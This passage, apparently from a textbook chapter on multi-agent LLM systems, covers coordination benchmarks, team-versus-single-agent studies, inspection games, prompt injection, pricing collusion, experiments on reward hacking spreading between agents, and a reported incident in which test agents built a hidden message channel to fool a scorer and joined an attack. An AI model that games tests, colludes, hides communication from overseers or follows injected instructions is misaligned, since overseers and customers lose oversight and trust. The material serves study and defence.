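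LLM agents find this kind of reasoning difficult. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test based on two cooperative games, Overcooked and Hanabi. Agents did well when everyone clearly knew the same things, but did worse the more they had to reason about what their partners knew. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. The study also included groups whose members each held part of the information needed for a decision. According to a Chinese account of the study by 冷眸, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), even the best groups chose correctly only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with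 all the information.

### τ²-bench: guiding a customer

In technical support, the customer often has to do part of the work. Barres and colleagues designed the telephone-support tasks in τ²-bench as a Dec-POMDP to test this. The customer's phone has a fault, such as no mobile data. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing the company's records, and the customer has 30 for checking and adjusting the phone. For example, the agent can enable roaming on the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode or read the status bar. The agent and customer take turns either using a tool or sending a message. A task succeeds if the phone ends up in the right condition.

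Barres and colleagues used 114 of the 2,285 tasks that a program had generated by combining small faults. Each of the 114 had two to nine faults. GPT-4.1 played the customer. As the agent, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. The GPT-4.1 agent scored 74% on the benchmark's retail tasks and 56% on its airline tasks, where the customer can only talk. Because the tasks differ, the lower telephone score doesn't by itself show that guiding a customer is the hard part.

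Barres and colleagues removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools. GPT-4.1's score then rose 18 percentage points to about 52%, and o4-mini's rose 25 points to about 67%. In a third version, the customer returned but the agent received the full list of steps in advance. This also raised scores, particularly for o4-mini, so the agents had trouble both working out what to do and getting someone else to do it.

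The drop of about 20 points reflects both the difficulty of guiding a customer and a difference in what the agents were told. The agent with all the tools received a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as success, whereas the agent with a customer had to find out what was wrong by asking. The gap shrank from between 30 and 40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones, where agents often failed even with all the tools. When working with a customer, agents completed almost no tasks that needed more than seven actions.

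Mistakes by the simulated customer explain some of the failures. Human reviewers found errors in 8 of 50 telephone conversations (16%), including 3 (6%) where the error made the task impossible. In retail and airline tasks, where only written instructions constrained the customer, the error rates were 40% and 47%. If 6% is typical, the customer's mistakes account for at most about 6 points of the drop. But with only 50 conversations reviewed, the true rate could be as high as about 17%, enough to account for most of the drop.

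Real customers also differ from the simulated one. Agents did better with a customer described as an office administrator comfortable with phones than with a retired librarian overwhelmed by technology. Oddly, they did no better with a customer who had no description than with the librarian. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice.

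Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *MM-tau-p²*, extended the test to speech and to agents that have information about the type of customer. According to the language models that judged the conversations, agents almost always asked for clarification when they needed it, but they also often asked when they already had enough information. Purwar and Choudhary also criticised how τ²-bench checks some tasks. For example, it can reject a correct calculation because the agent wrote "2+1" instead of "1+2". This problem affects retail tasks but not the telephone results, which depend only on the phone's final state.

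Newer models do much better on τ²-bench as a whole. In the GRADUS results, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 90% of single runs and GPT-5.2 in 86%. If they do as well on the telephone tasks as on the rest, the gap has shrunk to at most 10 points for Opus 4.5 and 14 for GPT-5.2, because having all the tools can't raise a score above 100%. The overall scores don't include a run without the customer, so it's still unclear whether the gap has closed.

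A phone company could avoid the problem by letting the agent control the customer's phone remotely, but that would give the agent much more authority, and the customer could no longer refuse a step that looked wrong. A more cautious option is to let the agent read the phone's settings but not change them. The agent could then check whether the customer had turned off airplane mode, and the customer would still make each change and could refuse to.

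### How teams of LLM agents fail

Developers also build teams entirely of LLM agents, for example with one that plans, one that writes code and one that tests it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of what goes wrong. Its first version covered 150 tasks in five frameworks for building such teams, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the dataset later grew to more than 1,600 annotated records from seven frameworks. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in three categories. The table shows most of them, taken from the list in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026).

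| Category | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Design of the system | Ignoring the task's instructions or the assigned role, repeating steps, losing earlier parts of the conversation |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking when something is unclear, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own stated reasoning |
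| Checking the work | Stopping too early, not checking the result properly, approving a wrong result |

Cemri and colleagues defined the agents' roles more clearly and organised their work better, but these changes alone weren't enough. They also argued that better models wouldn't be enough, because even a group of capable individuals can fail if the organisation is badly designed.

A single agent could also make most of the mistakes in the table. The taxonomy describes how teams fail, but not how many of those failures a single agent would have avoided. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the taxonomy also doesn't help a developer predict which failures a particular design will produce. One failure often has several causes. For example, an agent might withhold the carrier's record because nobody told it that it was responsible for the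 record, and a checker might then approve the refund without noticing that the record was missing. A newer taxonomy, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), therefore allows several labels for each failure.

### Comparing a team with one agent

To find out whether a team is worth having, researchers have to give a single agent the same job and the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this at Google and MIT with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

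- Independent: the agents work separately, and their answers are simply joined together at the end.
- Centralised: a lead agent divides up the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised: the agents debate with each other until they agree.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the others, who can also talk among themselves.

Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per attempt. The agents in a team had to share this budget. The table gives average success rates for the single agent and two of the four kinds of team.

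| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |

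The decentralised team did best on web research (35%) and office work (66%), but only slightly better than a single agent. Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents. That average is of little use to a developer, since individual results range from an 81% improvement to a 70% decline.

The financial tasks can easily be split among agents. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent combines their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The team's messages used tokens that the agents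 needed for planning.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that once a single agent completes more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse. This threshold correctly predicted 15 of the 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks. But it is the ratio of two uncertain statistical estimates. One can't be distinguished from zero, and the other became much less certain once the analysis allowed for results from the same benchmark being related. The office tasks are also an exception, because the decentralised team improved on a single agent that already scored 63%. The 45% figure is a reason for developers to test a single agent first, but it is too unreliable to rule out a team without testing one.

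The study also reports that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' reasoning. But the teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

Communication grew faster than team size. A single agent averaged 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Extending the trend to ten agents gives about 157 turns. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in a team of seven, while a decentralised team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Eight isn't necessarily the best size, because the measure doesn't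 include the quality of the applications, and total token use kept rising in larger teams.

Anthropic's results for research tasks resemble those for financial tasks. In 2025, it reported that a Claude Opus 4 agent leading several Claude Sonnet 4 agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. The advantage was greatest for questions that agents could investigate in several directions at once. However, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2026 study in which single agents with the same tools and information as teams often matched or beat them at much lower cost.

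A team can also look more efficient than it is because it takes on a different job. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. As 冷眸 reports, they found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, or roughly 100,000 per flaw, while agents working separately found 21 using about 6.5 million, or roughly 310,000 per flaw. But about half of the team's finds were in parts of the code that the separate agents weren't asked to search. In the parts that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so a company that wanted to find as many as possible would have reason to use both methods.

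### One agent for each person

A team may also form because several people each bring their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four such situations, in which the agents had to share resources such as a computing budget, a body of code or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

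The comparison resembles the one in τ²-bench, since a single agent that serves everyone knows all their requests. The setup isn't strictly a Dec-POMDP, because each separate agent is responsible for a different person's wishes. The separate agents sometimes stalled as the team grew, overrode other people's requests, or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

The best remedy depended on the situation. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. For group food orders, blocking each agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than retrying did. A rule like this changes the environment so that agents have the information before they act, and it works even if they are bad at guessing what the others know.

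These experiments are expensive to repeat: *Worse Together* reports that running the benchmark's 74 scenarios once with a team of Claude Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens. Software scored the outcomes, but Claude judged whether agents had made things up or acted without consent, and the researchers didn't check those judgements against human ones.

### Very large teams

Teams of dozens or hundreds of agents have nonetheless completed very large projects. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into a form computers can run. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, and writing it took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

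In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped coordinating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements to be proved and their dependencies, so any agent could look up what was ready to work on. This supports Cemri and colleagues' view that organisation matters as well as the model's ability.

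Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, reproduced the proof without that platform in 28.7 hours. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that the team used a third as many output tokens and that the new proof was a seventh as long. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in an ordinary database, and submitted proofs to a shared store where a grader checked them. Beyond this, Anthropic only told the lead to divide up the work and the helpers to expect assignments.

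The agents had a head start. They received 60 statements to prove, 59 of them intermediate milestones, along with the necessary definitions and 47 results from the first proof. They also ran on a newer model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the saving came from better teamwork. It also didn't compare the team with a single agent, though one agent would have needed more than three years to work as many hours as the whole team.

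A simple calculation shows why a shared record allows much larger teams. Suppose a backlog of refund claims would take one agent 100 hours. If each agent in a team of n also spends an hour catching up with each colleague, the team takes

100/n + (n − 1) hours

The finishing time is shortest with 10 agents, at 19 hours. They are about five times as fast as one agent but use 190 hours of agent time, nearly twice as much. If one agent had to do half the work before the rest could start, the fastest team would have seven agents and take 63 hours. But if the claims are independent and each agent can catch up in an hour by reading a shared record, regardless of team size, 100 agents can finish in two hours, using 200 hours of agent time, only slightly more than the team of 10.

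Proofs in Lean suit this arrangement unusually well. Agents can work on many statements at once, the database shows everyone which are finished, and Lean rejects any invalid proof before others build on it. Few other jobs have such a reliable checker. A mistake in a shared record can mislead the whole team, and agents can also learn to cheat from each other.

A team is therefore likely to beat a single agent when the work divides into independent parts, each part is easy to check, and finishing sooner is worth the extra tokens. The overhead of coordination tends to outweigh its benefits when each step depends on the last, when agents must combine scattered information by talking, or when one agent already does the job well. A shop with a thousand unrelated claims could split them among many agents, provided a shared record prevents two agents from paying the same claim. A single complicated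 claim should usually stay with one agent that can see both the customer's message and the carrier's record.

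## Opponents and large populations of agents

A dishonest customer wants the refund agent to misjudge the claim. A partner who shares the agent's goal may mislead it by accident, but an opponent looks for weaknesses in its policy and changes tactics when the policy changes. The share of claims that are false therefore depends partly on how the agent treats claims.

This makes past averages misleading. Suppose 10% of last year's claims were false, when human clerks handled them and customers knew that the clerks sometimes telephoned the carrier. At that rate, the cheapest policy for a new agent is to pay every claim without checking. But once customers learn that the agent never checks, more of them will make false claims, and the 10% figure will no longer apply. The economist Robert Lucas made the same point about government policy in 1976, arguing that a statistical pattern that holds under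 one policy may not hold under another.

The desk that paid too quickly also changed its customers' behaviour. Those customers weren't trying to outwit the agent, though, so the shop could have measured the new claim rate through a gradual launch. Opponents may respond again each time the agent adjusts, so a rate measured this month may be wrong by next month.

### Stochastic games and equilibrium

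A *stochastic game*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is an MDP with several players. The next state depends on everyone's actions, as in a Dec-POMDP, the model for cooperative teams. But each player i has its own reward, Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), instead of a shared one. In the basic version, all the players see the state.

With one opponent, the refund agent faces these transition probabilities:

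P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ over a₂ of π₂(a₂ | s) × P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

Here π₂(a₂ | s) is the probability that the opponent chooses action a₂ in state s. The agent can estimate the left-hand side from past data. If π₂ never changes, the agent is in an ordinary MDP and the estimate stays valid. If the opponent changes π₂ in response to the agent's policy, the estimate becomes wrong even though the rules of the game are the same.

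Each player's best policy depends on what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for an *equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected total reward by changing only their own policy. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for anyone. A game can have several equilibria, and real players may never reach one.

### How often to check a claim

Suppose a dishonest customer gains 100 if the shop pays a false claim and loses 200 if the shop catches them, perhaps because it closes their account. The shop checks a random share q of claims, and each check catches 90% of false ones. The average gain from a false claim is then

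100 × (1 − 0.9q) − 200 × 0.9q = 100 − 270q

This is zero when q is 100/270, or about 37%. If the shop checks more often than that, cheating loses money on average. Game theorists call this kind of problem an *inspection game*.

The calculation leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing honest customers. If the shop checks claims against the carrier's record, the record will also show "delivered" for 20% of honest claims. With 900 honest claims a month, the shop would check 333 of them and wrongly refuse 67. At 300 each, those refusals would cost 20,000 a month, and the checks another 1,667. Paying 100 false claims a month would cost 10,000. Deterrence based on the carrier's record therefore saves money only if more than about 217 people a month would otherwise cheat.

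If a more accurate check caught just as many false claims and never accused an honest customer, the shop could pay up to 65 per check, 13 times the price of the carrier's record, before its total cost reached the same level.

The shop may also find it hard to keep checking. If the checks deter everyone, all the claims are honest, and each further check wastes money and risks losing a good customer. An agent that minimises the cost of each claim will stop checking, and cheating will pay again. So there is no equilibrium in which nobody cheats. If enough people are willing to cheat, the share of false claims, x, settles where paying without a check costs the same as checking:

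100x = 5 + 10x + 60(1 − x)

The right-hand side adds the price of the check to the losses from false claims it misses and honest customers it makes the shop refuse. At the solution, 43% of claims are false, the same share at which checking first became worthwhile when customers didn't react. The shop checks 37% of claims, so dishonest customers neither gain nor lose on average. With 900 honest claims a month, there are about 688 false ones, and the shop loses about 68,800.

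If the shop instead commits to checking just over 37% of claims whatever it finds, the false claims stop and the shop loses about 21,700. The rate of checking is almost the same in both cases, but here customers can expect the shop to keep checking after the cheating has stopped. The manager should therefore set the rate in ordinary software rather than let the agent decide whether each check is worth its cost. The software should also pick the claims at random, because an LLM agent may pick them in a pattern that customers can learn.

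Checks cannot deter a customer who opens a new account for each false claim. This customer loses nothing when the shop closes an account, so the average gain is 100 − 90q, which is still 10 if the shop checks every claim (q = 1). Other customers may cheat because they think the shop checks less often than it does. Announcing the checking rate helps only with this group.

### Opponents who write what the agent reads

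A false claimant lies about a parcel, but an attacker can go further with *prompt injection*, which is text written so that the agent mistakes it for an instruction. For example, a line in an email might say that a manager has already approved the refund and the agent should pay it at once. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the agent's instructions. In an indirect attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that reaches the agent through a tool, such as a web page, a file or somebody else's email.

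In a POMDP, the agent learns from an observation only if some states make it more likely than others. An attacker who writes the observation can make it equally likely in every state. A message claiming that the carrier has confirmed the loss is as easy to write for a false claim as for an honest one, so it should not change the agent's belief. An LLM agent receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, so the message may also change what the agent tries to do. The attacker can use the hidden text to instruct the agent to leave the attack out of its report, so that an overseer who reads only the reports sees a normal refund.

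Direct attacks now rarely work on the strongest models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's August 2026 results. Hidden instructions succeeded far more often, in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

A model's vulnerability to attack can vary widely between environments. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

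Repetition matters because an attacker can message the shop many times. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 23 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. At a 17.8% success rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts on Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have included a success, but about a fifth of the attacks failed on all 200 attempts. As with ordinary mistakes, some situations are much harder for the model than others, but an attacker can deliberately look for the hard ones.

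Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's software. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of hidden instructions.

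Zero successes in 129 scenarios is strong evidence of improvement, but it is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios. The failure rate also depends on who is attacking. When OpenAI tested the older GPT-5.1, human attackers succeeded in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find such attacks, succeeded in 84%. A model that resists current attackers may therefore fail against future ones, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The shop should assume that an attack will occasionally work and limit how much money it can lose from one message.

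### Competitors who stop competing

Agents with separate goals can also harm other people by cooperating with each other. Suppose two shops each have an agent that sets the price of the same kettle every week. If both charge 12, each shop earns 100. If both charge 10, each earns 60. If only one cuts its price to 10, it earns 140 and the other earns 20.

In a single week, each agent does better by charging 10, whatever the other does. Over many weeks, each can charge 12 for as long as the other does, and switch permanently to 10 if the other ever cuts its price. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the high price earns 100 a week, which is worth 100/(1 − 0.9), or 1,000. Cutting the price earns 140 now and 60 a week afterwards, which is worth 680. The high price is an equilibrium whenever the discount factor is at least 0.5. Charging 10 every week is also an equilibrium, and it is better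 for customers.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer simulated a market with GPT-4 agents. Each agent repeatedly set prices for one firm, and the agents could communicate only through those prices. They quickly settled on higher prices than competition would produce, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected the prices.

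The model is old, and a simulated market is far simpler than a real one. But the result poses a problem for overseers, because each agent's log may contain nothing worse than a sensible decision not to undercut a rival. Overseers can detect the harm only by comparing the market's prices with what they would have been under competition, and a shop that owns just one of the agents can't do that from its own records.

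### How cheating spreads

When agents can see each other's work, one agent's bad behaviour can change how the rest behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 preregistered experiments with a total of 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent either submitted code that failed the faulty test or reported the problem. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates'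 submissions from the previous round, usually labeled as accepted or rejected by the automatic check.

The results below come from several of the experiments, all with the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
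| A team record with a cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| A team record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The second row shows how cheating could start without an example to copy. In teams of 4 and 16, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to the sentence about acceptance in the team's instructions. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated, compared with 30 of 68 lone agents who received it.

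An accepted cheat might encourage other agents to copy it because it seems to give them permission, or because it shows them a method that works. One experiment supports both explanations. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%. The code was the same, so the apparent permission must matter. But two thirds of the agents still copied a cheat they knew had been penalised, which suggests that seeing a working method matters too.

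Catching a cheat is therefore not enough if it stays in the record. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Deleting rejected work from the record is the obvious remedy, but Vaid hasn't tested it.

Models differed considerably. GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases when the record contained one accepted cheat, and in 9% when it contained none. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could. Other Claude models may not be as reliable, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

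Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the check had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the check had accepted it. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two. The warning's location also mattered, since a note above an honest agent's code in the record had almost no effect.

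Cheating also carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Among agents that had seen an empty record both times, 32% cheated on the second problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, little more than that baseline. This gives a shop a reason to start a new session for each claim.

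The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

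The planted cheater can't have caused all of this directly, because it had only six neighbours, and 11% of a network's 191 ordinary agents is about 21. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and ran a further experiment to find out why. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, but none did when the record was empty. Agents apparently learn from honest failures that following the rules won't get their work accepted. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads also depends heavily on the task.

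The experiments have other limits. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases. But each comparison changed only one or two features of what the agents saw, so the effect of an accepted cheat is hard to attribute to anything else.

### A population that nobody planned

Vaid's experiment gave its agents a shared record. OpenAI, by contrast, intended its agents to work in complete isolation when it launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to exchange messages (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). More than 50 were using it within hours, and they sent over 70,000 messages and files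 in less than a week. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The test's designers had in effect treated it as a single-agent environment in the textbook's classification. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They tried together to find a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and the attack grew out of this effort. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

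They also began to coordinate their cheating. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and the group reached milestones that its members couldn't have reached alone. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments made while it was active. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to that agent.

A hidden channel like this also undermines any estimate of reliability that treats repeated runs as separate evidence. An agent that does no serious damage in 300 runs probably has a damage rate below 1%, but only if the runs are independent. If the agents can read each other's messages, the 300 runs may amount to a single trial of whether the group finds a way to cheat.

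Three people spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the communication, so the count of 1,200 is approximate. OpenAI limited the investigation to a period ending on July 13. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same title OpenAI's statement that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. The designers had therefore misjudged the number of actors for at least two months.

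### Types of failure

A report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but fail to work together, as when the message agent and the delivery agent misjudge each other's policies. In conflict, agents with different goals leave each other worse off than they need to be. The inspection game comes close, since at its equilibrium the shop loses heavily while the dishonest customers gain nothing on average. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them not to, as the pricing agents did.

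The ExploitGym agents colluded against an overseer. They coordinated well, and better coordination would have made the incident worse. Developers who train agents to cooperate should therefore also test what the agents cooperate on when nobody has asked them to.

Vaid's results don't fit neatly into any of the three types, because agents can copy a cheat without agreeing on anything, competing for anything or even wanting the same outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists such mechanisms separately, as risk factors. One is network effects, where a change in one agent can spread through its connections to others. The others are information asymmetries, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (where a group acts like a single agent) and multi-agent security.

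Some of these failures may not be any single organisation's responsibility. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, point out that failures can arise from interactions outside any one organisation's controls. If the two kettle shops' agents keep prices high, neither shop can fix the problem by inspecting its own agent, and neither has much reason to try.

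### From laboratory results to deployed risk

These results probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. Vaid chose tasks in which honest work always failed the visible test, and many of the ExploitGym agents also had tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. A refund agent can usually do its job within the rules, so it has less to gain from cheating. Attack success rates are also measured per attempt, so the number of successful attacks depends on how often attackers try. If 10 of the shop's 1,000 messages a month contained hidden instructions and 3% of those worked, the shop would face about one successful attack every three months. TechRepublic stresses that OpenAI's percentages aren't the probability of a real breach.

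Deployed agents may also have protection that test agents lack. OpenAI says it monitors all tool use by the deployed GPT-6 Astra for signs of misaligned behaviour, but adds that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

Tests can also understate the risk. Testing one agent at a time would have found a 7% cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Luna and missed the 94% rate. Some models recognise that they are being tested, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its own evaluations. Real attackers can keep adapting as long as the agent is in use, and real populations of agents can be larger and last much longer than five rounds. On ExploitGym, nobody planted the first cheat or gave the agents a shared record, yet the result was more serious than anything in Vaid's experiments.

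The percentages probably won't carry over to a refund desk. The comparisons within an experiment are a better guide, because they show which changes to the environment make agents behave worse. Labelling work "accepted" before anyone has properly checked it is one such change, and shops can easily do this by accident. If a refund record marks every completed payment as "approved", a later agent may read that as proof that such claims are fine to pay.

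A shop could test for this before deployment by giving twenty copies of its agent a record containing one wrongly approved refund, giving another twenty a clean record, and counting how many in each group pay a similar false claim. Twenty copies per group would easily reveal an effect as large as Vaid's, but the shop would need a few hundred per group to detect a rise from 1% to 5%.

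## The number of states and actions, and the cost of planning

A few hundred runs can show how the refund agent reacts to one wrongly approved payment in its record. But the agent's decision may also depend on the size of the refund, the customer's history, the carrier and many other facts. If 20 yes-or-no facts matter to a claim, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states, and each further fact doubles the number. A few hundred runs in every state would add up to hundreds of millions.

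### How fast the possibilities multiply

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. The simulated phone in the Gaia2 benchmark gives an agent 101 tools. Ten tool calls can therefore follow 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, different sequences of tool names, even ignoring the inputs to each tool.

The number of policies grows even faster, because a policy has to choose an action for every history of observations the agent might have. Suppose the refund agent can pay, refuse or ask at each step, and receives one of two observations after each action. There is one possible history before the first action (the empty one), two before the second, four before the third and eight before the fourth. A four-step policy therefore chooses one of three actions for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 histories, so there are 3¹⁵ policies.

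| Steps | Histories to cover | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | 14 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁹ |

Planning can be easy even when the number of possible policies is huge. An MDP with a million states and three actions has a number of policies that is about 500,000 digits long, but a computer can find the best one by working backwards from the last step. For each state, it compares the three actions using the values it has already calculated for the states they lead to. If each action can lead to ten states, one backward step takes about 30 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in under a second.

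This shortcut works because the best action in an MDP depends only on the current state. In a POMDP, the agent doesn't see the state, so the best action depends on its belief, and the number of beliefs it might reach can grow as fast as the number of histories.

### Continuous values and finer grids

Many quantities vary smoothly, so a designer could divide their ranges into intervals to get a finite number of cells. The state of a robot arm with six joints is 12 numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing each number's range into 10 intervals gives 10¹² cells, and using 100 intervals gives 10²⁴. But a coarse grid may put two states in the same cell when they need different actions, such as a gripper that has just touched a glass and one that hasn't quite reached it.

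Continuous actions cause the same problem. Luo and colleagues explain that an agent can't list the value of every possible action, so its network usually outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the agent draws its action from that. This avoids dividing the actions into a grid, but training may settle on a policy that is far from the best, even though no small change improves it.

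A belief assigns a probability to each state, so beliefs are continuous even when the states are discrete. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) notes that a grid of beliefs has to grow exponentially with the number of hidden states. For example, three yes-or-no facts give eight states. If the agent rounds each probability to a multiple of 10%, it has 19,448 possible beliefs, and if it rounds to the nearest 1%, it has about 26 billion.

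Text is discrete, but there are still too many possible messages to list. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible messages of 50 tokens. This number overstates the difficulty, since most of the messages are gibberish and many of the rest mean the same thing as each other. But a planner can't assume that messages with similar wording have similar effects, because adding the word "not" can reverse what a message does.

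### How hard planning is in the worst case

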